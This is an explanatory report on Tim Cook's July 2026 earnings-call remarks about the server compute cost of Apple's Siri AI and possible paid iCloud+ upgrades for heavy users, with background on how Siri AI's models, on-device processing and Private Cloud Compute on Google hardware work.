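# Tim Cook's July 2026 remarks on the cost and pricing of Siri AI

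## Siri AI, iCloud+ and the cost of running AI on servers

Siri AI is the rebuilt, conversational version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, computers and watches. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and released it in beta on 14 September. On 30 July, before the release, Tim Cook told analysts on his last earnings call as Apple's chief executive that the company had no complete plan for the computing cost of Siri AI. He said heavy users would be able to buy higher plans of iCloud+, Apple's monthly storage subscription.

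Cook's remarks connect an AI assistant to Apple's much older storage business. This section explains why Apple would connect the two by describing what the new Siri does, why some of its answers cost Apple money each time, and what iCloud+ sold before AI was added.

### What Siri AI does

The older Siri worked mostly through short voice commands, such as asking for a timer, a phone call or a weather forecast, and gave one response to each. eWeek's *WWDC26* (2026), a report on the June announcement at Apple's yearly developer conference, describes the new version as a more conversational assistant that can use a user's own information, search the web and take actions inside apps. It also calls the overhaul "long-delayed".

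Apple (2026) gave examples of each ability in its June announcement. Siri AI can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, or a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. It can answer questions about what is on the screen and search the web for the date of the next solar eclipse. Users can ask follow-up questions after almost any answer, and a separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them across their devices. Siri AI also drafts and edits text, and answers questions about what the phone's camera is pointed at.

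The larger change is that one request can now trigger several steps. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) gives an example from the September release. A user asks what a relative suggested doing on an upcoming visit. Siri searches the user's messages and finds that the relative wanted to bake a family recipe. It can then find the instructions in an earlier email and add the ingredients to a grocery list.

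Apple Intelligence covers all of Apple's AI features, including Siri AI, photo editing, browsing help in Safari and image generation in the Image Playground app. News coverage often swaps the names Apple Intelligence and Siri AI, which causes confusion about pricing. On the day it announced Siri AI, Apple published a broader press release, *WWDC26* (2026), which attached daily limits to "some Apple Intelligence features, including image generation". That wording covers more than Siri and leaves open whether every Siri request counts toward the limits.

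Apple had promised much of this in June 2024, when it announced a smarter, context-aware Siri that it then failed to deliver for nearly two years, according to TechCabal's *From Siri AI to iOS27* (2026). In May 2026 Apple sought approval for a $250 million settlement of a class action over the missing features, covering roughly 36 million iPhones sold between June 2024 and March 2025. Millions of people had therefore bought iPhones while the improved Siri was promised but undelivered, before Cook spoke about selling extra use of Siri AI.

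### Who could use it at launch

Siri AI was released in September in English only, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish planned for October (Apple, 2026). Apple announced the arrival of more languages in a news item dated 26 October. Apple Intelligence as a whole already worked in several other languages, including German and Italian.

MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) told readers that they had to join a waitlist to get Siri AI, in addition to installing iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system. Whatever Apple's reason for it, a waitlist lets new users in gradually, which spreads out the load they add to the servers. Siri AI also needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, although iOS 27 itself runs on the iPhone 11 and later.

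Siri AI was mostly or wholly unavailable in two large markets. In China, Apple withheld it and the other new Apple Intelligence features while it worked through regulatory requirements. In the European Union, Apple offered Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones or iPads. It was also unavailable on Apple Watches there, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI to run it.

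Apple blamed the delay of Siri AI in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, a law that requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) argued that regulators' reading of the law would force the company to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps. Apple had proposed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, which it would phase in over 18 months. According to Apple, which is one side of the dispute, the European Commission rejected that proposal and every other one. Holt's *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27* (2026) reported on release day that access in the EU and China was still unsettled.

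### Why an answer from a server costs money

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer a request. Before that, during training, engineers adjust the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until its outputs are good enough. Those numbers stay fixed during inference. The software splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model then computes its answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another round of arithmetic, so long answers take more computation than short ones. Long requests also take more, because the model has to process the whole request before it can answer. With a follow-up question, it usually has to process the earlier conversation too.

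Compute cost is the cost of running the chips and data centres that perform inference, including the power they use. Apple's models run partly on the user's device and partly on servers, and who pays for the computation depends on where it runs.

A request that runs on the phone itself costs Apple almost nothing extra. The customer paid for the chip when buying the phone and pays for the electricity that charges it. Apple's spending on designing the chip and developing the model stays the same whether the owner asks one question a day or two hundred.

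A server request uses machines that Apple must own or rent. The electricity for a single answer is small. Capacity usually costs more, because a company needs enough chips to serve its busiest hour, and those chips lose value whether or not anyone is using them. One more question on a quiet night adds very little. Millions more questions a day mean more machines. Over a month the bill comes down to a multiplication:

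*server cost = users × requests per user × share of requests that reach a server × average cost of a server request*

Apple's engineers can reduce server costs by keeping more requests on the device or by making each server answer cheaper. Users decide how many requests they make, unless Apple sets a limit.

The cost of serving Siri AI can vary widely between users. If each server request cost Apple one cent, a figure used here only for illustration, someone who made five requests a day would cost the company $1.50 over a 30-day month, and someone who made a hundred a day would cost $30. Over four years with the same phone, the totals would be $72 and $1,440, the second of which is more than many phones cost. The heavier user would cost Apple twenty times as much as the lighter one whatever the price per request.

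The ongoing cost of running AI on servers fits badly with the way Apple sells phones. A buyer pays once, and Apple earns most of its profit from that customer at the sale. If the phone then sends requests to a server for years, Apple has to keep paying to process them. It can try to cover that cost in the price of the phone, but it has to guess at future use, and light users subsidize heavy ones.

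Storage is easier to price than an AI assistant. A customer who rents 200 GB pays every month and cannot store more than that, so Apple knows the most that the customer can cost. Many subscribers will also leave part of their space empty. An AI assistant with no limit on use has no maximum cost per customer. A daily cap sets one, and a monthly fee brings in revenue as Apple incurs the cost of running the assistant.

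### iCloud+ before AI

iCloud is Apple's online storage service for backups, photos and files. Everyone with an account gets 5 GB free, and iCloud+ is the paid version, which Apple bills monthly. SlashGear's *iCloud Storage* lists five US plans, and the table adds what each works out to per terabyte (1,000 GB).

| Plan | US price per month | Price per terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GB | $0.99 | $19.80 |
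| 200 GB | $2.99 | $14.95 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | $5.00 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | $5.00 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | $5.00 |

Internxt's *iCloud+ Pricing Plans (2026) and the Best Private Alternatives* lists the same five prices. Internxt sells a competing storage service, so its page is more reliable on prices than on the merits of iCloud+. MacRumors' *Apple Highlights Five Perks for iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage* (2025) gives the same lowest and highest prices.

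From 2 TB upward, the price is proportional to the storage, so the 12 TB plan costs six times as much as the 2 TB plan. The largest plan was 2 TB until September 2023, when Apple added the 6 TB and 12 TB plans, as MacRumors' *Apple Launches New 6TB and 12TB iCloud+ Plans* (2023) reported. Apple designed both for people with a great many files, recommending the 6 TB plan to photographers and people who make videos or other content, and the 12 TB plan to "advanced users". Someone who upgrades to either plan for Siri AI also pays for storage they may not need.

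iCloud+ subscribers get other services along with storage. Apple's *iCloud+ plans and pricing* lists Private Relay, which hides a user's internet address from websites, and Hide My Email, which creates stand-in email addresses. It also lists custom email domains, an app for event invitations and storage for video from home security cameras. The 200 GB plan covers up to five cameras, and plans of 2 TB and above cover any number. So Apple was already using the size of a storage plan to decide how much of another service a customer got. In June 2026 it extended the practice to AI, giving subscribers on most iCloud+ plans increased access to the limited features.

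A subscriber can also share a plan with up to five other family members. Six people splitting the 2 TB plan evenly pay about $1.67 each per month. Sharing hardly changes Apple's storage costs, since they divide one fixed amount of space. But six people can send six times as many requests to Apple's servers as one person, so Apple's cost for a shared plan depends on whether the family also shares a single allowance of requests.

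### The earnings call and the people on it

Publicly traded US companies report their results every three months. Most large ones then hold an earnings call, a conference call that anyone can listen to. The chief executive and the finance chief usually read prepared statements about the quarter and comment on the next one. They then take questions from analysts, who work for banks and investment firms and advise investors on what the shares are worth.

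Analysts ask about costs because they are forecasting profit, and a popular new feature can raise revenue but still lower profit. They closely watch gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. If a $10 subscription costs $3 to provide, the gross margin is 70 percent. If server use adds $2 to that cost and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 50 percent. An analyst who hears that hundreds of millions of devices may start sending requests to servers will want to know how much those requests will cost and whether customers will pay for them.

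Executives prepare for such questions but answer them live on the call. Their answers are good evidence of what management was thinking that day, but Apple's published terms are a better source for what customers will eventually pay. On 30 July, the general release of Siri AI was still more than six weeks away, so Apple did not yet know how much the public would use it.

Cook had been chief executive for 15 years. Kevan Parekh, the finance chief, is responsible for Apple's margins and spending. Apple had announced in April that John Ternus, its senior vice president of hardware engineering, would become chief executive on 1 September. Cook would become executive chairman and help with certain parts of the business, including relations with policymakers.

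Ternus was 51 when Apple named him (Smith, 2026). His background is in devices, and the Associated Press credits him with work on the Apple Watch, AirPods and the Vision Pro. He had been in the job for 13 days when Apple released Siri AI to the public, so he was now responsible for settling the open question about its cost that Cook had described in July.

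## What Cook said on the 30 July earnings call

*One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026) contains a transcript of the whole call. Cook discussed the cost of running Siri AI in two answers to analysts and touched on it indirectly in a third. A second transcript, *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), differs slightly but has the same key phrases.

In his prepared remarks, Cook praised Siri AI and mentioned that its models run both on devices and on servers, but he gave no costs or prices. Parekh's only mention of the cost of running AI in his prepared remarks was about what customers pay. He said Disney's creative teams were running AI on their own Macs to reduce their "cloud token costs", the fees that outside companies charge for processing AI requests.

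### Michael Ng's question about recovering compute costs

Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs asked what Apple had learned from the public test version of iOS 27 and whether Siri AI would increase iPhone sales over the holidays. He also asked what usage in the test suggested about computing costs, and whether Apple could "recover some of those costs" through iCloud+. Ng had good reason to bring up iCloud+, since Apple had already linked the subscription to its AI limits in June.

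Cook spent more than half of his answer on how well developers, reviewers and the public had received Siri AI, then about 75 words on compute cost. He said it was "obviously early going for us" and that he didn't want to say Apple had "a complete plan". But Apple believed "there will be people that want to use it a lot", and it would offer them "some kind of upgrade possibilities" through iCloud+ so that they could "buy up the stack". He ended with "we'll see how the pickup for that is", meaning how many people would pay for an upgrade.

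Cook had reason to say it was early. The public test had started only a few weeks before, and people who install unfinished software are probably keener on new features than the average iPhone owner, so their usage would be an unreliable basis for a forecast. Cook gave no figures from the test and didn't answer the part of the question about holiday iPhone sales.

Cook also never said that upgrades would recover Apple's costs. When Ng asked about recovering them, Cook replied that there would be something to buy. An upgrade can bring in money and still cover only a small part of what a heavy user costs Apple.

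The "it" in "use it a lot" most naturally refers to Siri AI, which Cook had been talking about, but this isn't entirely clear. Ng had asked about usage of Apple Intelligence as a whole, and the daily limits Apple announced in June applied to a wider group of features than Siri AI.

Ng didn't ask him to explain. Suhasini Chandramouli, Apple's director of investor relations, had asked analysts to keep to two questions each, and Ng had used both.

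### Aaron Rakers' question about new markets

Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether AI would open more markets for Apple in the longer term. Cook said he saw enormous opportunities. He added that the ability to run "some percentage of requests on device" was strategic and "sort of a competitive weapon, if you will".

Neither of them mentioned cost, but the remark is relevant to it because a competitor whose assistant runs entirely on servers pays to process every request. Cook may also have been thinking of privacy, the advantage that *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026) connected with the remark.

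Cook didn't say what percentage of requests stay on the device, and the server bill depends heavily on it. If half stay there, Apple has to process twice as many on servers as it would if three quarters did.

### Wamsi Mohan's question about capital intensity

Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked whether Siri AI would change Apple's capital intensity, or how much it has to invest in long-lasting assets such as data centres relative to its sales. Mohan acknowledged that Apple could do a lot of the work on users' devices, but some requests would still go to Apple's own servers and those of other companies.

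This was a sensitive question for Apple's share price. According to Oreskovic, investors had come to like Apple staying out of the race to build AI data centres. A week earlier, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen 7 percent after it raised its forecast for the year's capital spending to more than $200 billion. Shrivastava (2026) reported in *Apple postQ* that Apple's capital spending for the quarter was $2.5 billion, down 29.1 percent from a year earlier. That is about 2.3 percent of the quarter's revenue.

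Cook didn't answer yes or no. Apple uses "a hybrid model", he said, with its own data centres and some capacity from outside cloud companies, which he didn't name. He said that Apple was spending "quite a bit more" on AI, and that the spending appeared in several lines of its accounts, including operating expenses and the cost of goods sold. (Snell's transcript has "OCOGS" for the second of these, apparently a slip for COGS, the usual abbreviation.)

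Cook then came back to Siri AI. "We'll see what Siri AI does from the cost side of it," he said. He added that people who use it a lot could "move up on an iCloud plan as well", and that the balance between the cost and these upgrades was "a bit uncertain at the moment".

This is the more revealing of the two answers about cost. Mohan hadn't mentioned iCloud, so this time Cook himself connected it to the cost of Siri AI, and he treated upgrades as a way to offset that cost. He also admitted that he didn't know how the two would balance.

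The answer does not resolve Mohan's question. Rent is a running cost, so if Apple rents most of the extra servers it needs, Siri AI could become expensive to run while capital spending barely changes. In his second question, Mohan asked Ternus about competition from possible OpenAI and SpaceX devices. Ternus replied briefly that Apple had a lot of opportunity and did not mention the cost of Siri AI.

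### What Cook committed to

In his answer to Ng, Cook used his firmest wording, "we will have", to commit Apple to offering heavy users some paid upgrade through iCloud+. This is still a statement of intent, since Chandramouli had opened the call with the standard warning that forward-looking statements carry risks and that Apple has no obligation to update them.

Cook did not say how much the extra use would cost, how much people would get, or when they could buy it. MacRumors guessed the same day, in *Apple Plans Paid iCloud+ Upgrades for Heavy AI Users* (2026), that prices might come with iOS 27 in September.

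He also gave no figure that would help estimate how much of the cost the upgrades would recover. Suppose again that each server request costs Apple one cent, and that a subscriber making a hundred requests a day moves from the 200 GB plan to the 2 TB plan. Apple collects another $7 a month, but the requests cost it $30, so the upgrade covers less than a quarter of their cost, even before counting the extra storage. If each request cost a tenth of a cent instead, the upgrade would bring in more than twice what the requests cost.

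In his answers, Cook didn't say how large any usage limit would be, and he didn't mention a separate subscription for Siri or a fee for basic use. MacRumors expected basic use to stay free, but Cook didn't promise that.

### The meaning of "buy up the stack"

In technology, a stack is a set of products or layers that build on one another. In Cook's answer, buying up the stack could mean moving to a bigger iCloud+ storage plan, or keeping the same plan and buying an AI add-on on top of it.

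People would pay different amounts under the two readings. If extra use comes with bigger plans, a subscriber with 200 GB would have to move to the 2 TB plan, going from $2.99 to $9.99 a month even if they didn't want the additional 1.8 TB of storage. A family that already pays for 2 TB might get the extra use without paying more. With an add-on, both would pay the same additional fee and their storage wouldn't change. Subscribers on the 12 TB plan, the largest, could buy more use only if Apple sold an add-on or created a larger plan.

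Cook's answer to Mohan suggests that he meant a bigger plan. To "move up on an iCloud plan" sounds like switching plans and would be a strange way to describe buying an add-on. Apple's June announcement had also tied increased access to the existing plans. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Details Supply Constraints, Memory Costs, and Siri AI Plans*, took Cook to mean higher iCloud+ tiers.

The add-on reading is also plausible. Apple had been selling several sizes of iCloud+ for years, so "some kind of upgrade possibilities" would be an odd way to describe only those. MacRumors thought the remark hinted at add-ons. 9to5Mac's *Heavy Siri AI usage could cost more than we expected* argued that Cook would have spoken more clearly if higher limits came with an iCloud+ subscription.

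That argument relies heavily on the phrasing of a live answer. Cook had just said that Apple had no complete plan, so he was likely to be vague. 9to5Mac also suggested that Apple might not have decided. Cook seems more likely to have meant the bigger plan, mainly because of the answer to Mohan. The wording would also fit a combination of the two, though, and no analyst asked him which he meant.

### The rest of the call and the fall in Apple's shares

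The seven analysts asked fourteen questions, counting each analyst's turn as two, and two of those questions were about the cost of Siri AI.

| Analyst | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Amit Daryanani, Evercore | Slower growth and supply shortages | Memory prices and suppliers |
| Michael Ng, Goldman Sachs | Apple's new device-leasing program | Siri AI, including compute costs |
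| Ben Reitzes, Melius Research | Supply shortages after September | Other chip manufacturers |
| Erik Woodring, Morgan Stanley | Supply contracts and product prices | Slower growth in services |
| Aaron Rakers, Wells Fargo | Whether customers were buying early | New markets from AI |
| Wamsi Mohan, Bank of America | Siri AI and capital intensity | Competition (to Ternus) |
| Samik Chatterjee, J.P. Morgan | Siri AI in China and Europe | Falling gross margin |

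Chatterjee's question about China and Europe is somewhat relevant to cost, because a later launch there delays server requests from those markets. Cook said Apple had received approval the week before to offer its original Apple Intelligence features in China, but that Siri AI would need more work there.

Supply took up much more of the call. Apple couldn't get enough device processors, which its suppliers make with the most advanced manufacturing methods. Cook blamed Apple's own demand forecasts, because the iPhone and Mac had sold much better than the company expected. He said the shortages would get significantly worse in the quarter ending in September and affect the iPad too.

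The other big problem was memory chips, whose prices had shot up because companies building AI data centres were buying so many of them. Cook compared the situation to a "hundred-year flood". Apple had already raised the prices of some Macs and iPads by up to $300, according to Fox Business' *Apple posts record June quarter as iPhone sales surge*. Demand for AI was therefore adding to Apple's costs before Siri AI had reached the general public.

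Apple expected memory to reduce its profit margins as well. Apple (2026) reported a gross margin of 50.1 percent for the June quarter, including about two percentage points from tariff refunds. Without them, the margin was 48.1 percent, and the midpoint of Apple's forecast for the next quarter was 46.5 percent. Parekh said that higher memory costs accounted for more than the whole decline, and that savings elsewhere partly offset them. He didn't mention Siri AI in his explanation.

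Apple forecast that revenue in the September quarter would grow 9 to 11 percent from a year earlier. Wall Street had expected about 12 percent, as Nellis reported. The shares, which had closed at $333.85 before the results, fell as much as 8 percent in after-hours trading and were later down about 6 percent. The next day they fell nearly 10 percent at one point and closed 7.4 percent lower, according to Choe (2026), in *Stocks finish wild month with Amazon rising, Apple sinking*. Apple lost roughly $360 billion of its market value of about $4.9 trillion.

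The market reports agree on the main causes of the fall in Apple's share price, though the fall can't show how investors took any single answer. Choe pointed to the revenue forecast and the shortage of components. Shrivastava added memory costs. Soni and Singh, in *Apple set to lose nearly $500 billion in value after weak forecast*, added slower growth in services, the part of Apple's business that includes iCloud+. None of them listed the cost of running Siri AI. The closest comment came from Morgan Stanley's analysts, whom Soni and Singh quoted as saying that AI wasn't clearly helping Apple's sales of products or services and that its "future monetization impact" was "still uncertain".

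## Which Siri AI requests reach a server, and whose server it is

Siri AI can answer a request on the user's device or on servers in Apple's or Google's data centres. Cook didn't say on the July call how many requests stay on the device, and Apple's technical documents don't give a figure either. They do explain which software makes the choice and which AI models it can choose from.

### How the device decides

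The System Orchestrator, which runs on the device, decides which Siri AI requests go to a server. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, described it to journalists on 8 June in a talk that 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* reports almost word for word.

Models on the device work out what the user said. The orchestrator can then search an index of the user's messages, emails and other content, look at what is on the screen, and find actions that apps offer, such as adding an item to a list. The index and the collection of app actions, which Apple calls the App Toolbox, work entirely on the device, so Siri can search years of email without sending the search to a server.

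A model still has to interpret what the search finds and write an answer. Federighi said a model on the device can do this alone for some requests. For more sophisticated questions, the orchestrator contacts a larger model in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing AI requests on servers without keeping the user's data. For current events, Siri also uses Apple's World Knowledge Service, which requires an internet connection. Looking up a fact isn't inference, though, and Apple hasn't said which model usually writes the answer afterwards.

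Apple has not disclosed the rule that separates simple requests from sophisticated ones. *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that the orchestrator decides based on the complexity of the request and the personal context it requires. In *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, Welch (2026) quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, saying the goal is "the best response at the lowest latency" (the shortest delay). Neither description mentions cost. Apple's privacy page of 14 September is no more specific. It says Apple Intelligence "may send" a request to a server when the task needs more computing power than the device has.

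Apple also hasn't said whether it ever changes which requests go to a server, for example by having devices handle harder questions when its servers are busy. That might make some answers worse.

*The local inference boundary*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, gives a longer list of factors, including the device's battery and temperature, the amount of text and the number of reasoning steps. These are plausible, but Apple hasn't confirmed them. Thoughtworks also reports that Apple often limits a session with an on-device model to 4,096 tokens, or very roughly 3,000 English words, while the server models accept 32,000 tokens. Those figures are for developers' own apps, and Siri's limits may differ. But a question about a long email thread could need a server just because the thread is too long for the on-device model.

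Users can turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report in Apple's privacy settings to see a log of the requests their devices send to Private Cloud Compute.

### The five models

Apple calls the new models its third generation of Apple Foundation Models, or AFM 3. The table is based on Apple's research post about them. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them generally needs more memory and computation to run.

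| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | On the device | General on-device tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | On devices with enough memory | Expressive voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not given | Apple's servers | General server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not given | Apple's servers | Making and editing images |
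| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not given | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and operating software tools |

The "D" in the image model's name stands for diffusion, a method that typically starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Apple built every model except AFM 3 Cloud Pro for its own chips.

Subramanya said that Apple had optimized AFM 3 Cloud, which Apple calls its server workhorse, for "latency and serving cost", so cost influenced the model's design. When Apple's graders compared the model with its 2025 predecessor on text, they preferred the new model on 64.7 percent of prompts and the old one on 8.7 percent.

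AFM 3 Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction by a further 10 percent or so for text and 14 percent for understanding images. On those results, sending every server request to Cloud Pro, the strongest model, would improve the average answer only modestly. Cloud Pro probably costs more per answer, though Apple hasn't said so, and if it does, Apple has good reason to save it for hard requests. The published results don't cover operating apps, where Cloud Pro may have a bigger advantage.

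### A timer, an edited photo and a grocery list

Setting a timer takes speech recognition and a single action in one app. The older Siri could do this offline starting with iOS 15, when Apple moved speech processing onto the device, according to MacRumors. It could also set alarms, open apps and change system settings offline. Apple hasn't published a list of what Siri AI does offline, but setting a timer doesn't require a larger model, so the request almost certainly needs no server inference.

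Generative photo edits usually reach a server. Apple's support page on usage limits lists three such tools among the features that rely on server models: Clean Up, which removes objects; Extend, which adds scenery around the edges; and Spatial Reframing, which changes the apparent camera angle. According to 9to5Mac, Spatial Reframing lets the user try out angles on the phone and sends the image to a server only when the user presses Save.

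The photo most likely goes to ADM 3 Cloud, on Apple's own servers. 9to5Mac reported that the editing tools combine device and cloud models, so parts of an edit may stay on the phone. For Image Playground, the device sends the description to Private Cloud Compute, where a model creates the picture.

In the third example, a request about a relative's visit ends with Siri adding a family recipe's ingredients to a grocery list. The device searches the messages and emails, and the App Toolbox supplies the action that changes the list. Between those steps, a model has to connect the relative's message to the email with the recipe, pick out the ingredients and choose the action.

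Apple uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro for complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", in which a model operates software to complete a task. The grocery list request may therefore run on Google Cloud, but Apple hasn't said which model handles it, and a smaller one might manage a task this short. If a server model does the work, the device has to send it the relevant text from the message and the email, but the index of everything else stays on the device.

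A task like this can also cost more than a single question. A model that uses tools typically chooses an action, receives the result and then decides what to do next. A single request that takes three actions could therefore need three or four rounds of inference, each processing more text than the last.

### How a phone runs a model with 20 billion parameters

A device normally runs a model from its working memory, called DRAM, which is fast but small. A recent iPhone has 8 or 12 GB of it. Flash storage, where the phone keeps photos and apps, is much larger but much slower. If each parameter took up half a byte, a common level of compression, a model with 20 billion parameters would need 10 GB. That is more memory than an 8 GB phone has, and it would leave a 12 GB phone only 2 GB for the operating system and open apps.

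AFM 3 Core Advanced gets around this by keeping the full model in flash and copying only part of it into working memory. Most of its parameters belong to groups called experts. When a prompt arrives, a small part of the model uses it to select the experts to load. Together with a set of shared experts that are always active, these form a smaller model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, which writes the response. At half a byte per parameter, that model would take 0.5 to 2 GB.

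Ordinary mixture-of-experts models also use only some of their parameters at a time, but they select them again for every token. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* explains that loading experts from flash that often is too slow, so such a model normally has to stay entirely in working memory. Suppose a phone copies 2 GB a second from flash and needs 1 GB of new experts. Loading them takes half a second, which is tolerable once at the start of an answer but would add 100 seconds if repeated for each token of a 200-token answer. Apple's model instead selects experts for the whole prompt and updates the selection only periodically while writing.

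The technique comes from Instruction-Following Pruning, which Apple's researchers published about a year earlier, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained* (2026). The technique also lets Apple match the model's size to the task. Apple tested the new voices and dictation with 1 billion active parameters, and its evaluators preferred the new dictation to the old by 44.7 percent to 17.6 percent.

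Apple's June list of devices that can run the model included the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, and the Vision Pro with an M5 chip. It also included iPads with an M4 chip or later and Macs with an M3 or later, provided they have at least 12 GB of memory. The standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB and doesn't qualify. Apple Intelligence had required 8 GB since its introduction, and MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026) pointed out that this was the first time Apple had required more.

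The number of active parameters doesn't fully explain the 12 GB requirement. AFM 3 Core uses all 3 billion of its parameters and runs on 8 GB phones, while Core Advanced can handle voice tasks with 1 billion active. Processing audio and images may need much more memory, or Apple may have wanted to leave more for other apps. eWeek's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* notes that Apple hasn't said whether 12 GB is a firm technical minimum or a cautious choice.

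Apple's servers don't have to do the work this model does on the phone. That is especially useful for speech, because a talking assistant has to generate audio for every reply and some people dictate all day.

But the saving looks narrow so far. MacRumors' *The iPhone 17 Can't Do This With Siri. The iPhone 18 Will* (2026) found that only the expressive voices and the improved dictation depend on the model, and that the rest of Siri AI works on phones with 8 GB of memory. Owners of those phones go without the new voices rather than getting them from a server. In *Proposing Expressive Siri Offload via Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for 8GB Devices*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user who tested iOS 27 asked Apple to provide the voices from its servers. That would create the server work that the on-device model avoids.

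The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) gives a different account, in which devices without the right hardware can run many features only through Private Cloud Compute. It doesn't name the features. Apple hasn't said that a 12 GB phone can answer Siri questions that an 8 GB phone has to send to a server, but if it can, Apple's server cost per user should fall as people replace their phones.

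### Private Cloud Compute in Apple's and Google's data centres

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 and at first ran it only in its own data centres, on its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published alongside the June announcement, names five requirements for the system:

- **Stateless computation:** a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
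- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology itself has to protect the data, so that users don't depend on a company's promise.
- **No privileged runtime access:** staff have no special way to look inside a running server, even to fix a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the system broadly.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can inspect the software and check that the servers really run it.

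Apple could build its own servers around these five requirements, but for AFM 3 Cloud Pro it wanted to use NVIDIA's latest GPUs in Google's machines. Apple kept the requirements, so the hardware had to protect users' data from the company operating it.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain Google's side of the arrangement in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Security features in Intel's processors and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs create trusted execution environments, sealed areas that other software on the same machine can't read. Google's Titan chip checks that the machine started with genuine, unaltered software. Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines, so that researchers can inspect the layer underneath Apple's programs.

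Before a phone sends any personal data, it checks cryptographic evidence from the server's hardware showing what the hardware is and what software it is running. NVIDIA calls this remote attestation. Apple's devices accept only server software that Apple has approved, so Google can't substitute its own version, even though it runs the data center.

Apple didn't want to rely on those sealed areas alone, so it added other safeguards. It keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system, which makes it harder for someone to secretly add a tampered machine. For parts that could leak user data if an attacker controlled them, Apple requires proof of integrity based on hardware from at least two independent suppliers. The servers also restart the shared inference software at short intervals and keep encryption keys on a separate virtual machine.

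Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer of 2026. InfoQ (2026) describes the arrangement as an expansion, with Apple's own servers still running in parallel. The companies haven't disclosed how much capacity Google provides or in which regions.

These guarantees could raise the cost of an answer, though no published source shows that they do. They limit Apple to certain machines, and a server that doesn't retain requests may have to redo work when the user asks a follow-up question. Apple's post doesn't mention cost, and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, says customers can protect data this way without losing GPU performance. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's report on its previous models, described the server model of the time as offering high quality at "competitive cost" on Private Cloud Compute. That model ran on Apple's chips, so the description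 is weak evidence of what the NVIDIA machines cost to run.

### Google's part in the models

Google and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement on 12 January (Google, 2026). Under the agreement, the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and the assistant Google builds with them.

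Many reports simplified this to say that Siri forwards hard questions to Gemini. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s Siri AI is not ‘Google Gemini with Apple branding’* (2026) denied that Siri AI is a rebranded Gemini, but still said that Apple's servers remove personal details from a request and then pass it to a Gemini model. Notebookcheck attributed Apple's image generation to Gemini. Apple's post contradicts this, saying that ADM 3 Cloud is an Apple model that runs on Apple's chips.

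Federighi said, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none." He said Apple also doesn't use any of the models Google offers its customers or rely on Google Search for facts. When Siri needs a server, the request goes to one of Apple's models inside Private Cloud Compute. If that model is AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Google's machines process the request, but Apple says Google can't read it. Users can separately turn on extensions. Siri may send requests to these extensions, and those requests appear in the same privacy report.

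Apple nevertheless used Google's technology to build the models. Subramanya said that Apple trained the four models for its own chips on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models. This is a form of distillation, in which a model is trained on the answers of a stronger one. Once trained, the new model can run without the stronger one, so an Apple model can set up a calendar event without sending a request to Gemini.

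The origin of AFM 3 Cloud Pro is less clear. Subramanya left it out of his description of the refining process and said only that its quality was similar to that of Google's best models. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* relays the view of Macworld's Jason Cross that it is essentially Google's standard model, probably with different training data. Cross is inferring this, and his view fits poorly with Federighi's denial and Apple's description of all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple hasn't said whether it started from an existing Gemini model. Even if Cross is right, the model runs under Apple's control and is separate from the Gemini service that Google's customers use.

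Many people had not expected Siri to use Google's data centres. Reports in 2025 said the new Siri would run entirely on Apple's own servers, and AI Tools Insight, a minor site, still described that as the original plan after the June announcement. The January statement said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute, which at the time existed only in Apple's data centres.

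Google then called itself Apple's "preferred cloud provider" on an earnings call. Wccftech's *Google Creates A Privacy Conundrum* reported a theory from Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Google might host Siri's inference while Apple kept other AI tasks on its own system. Apple instead divided the work by difficulty, so an ordinary Siri question that needs a server can stay in Apple's data centres.

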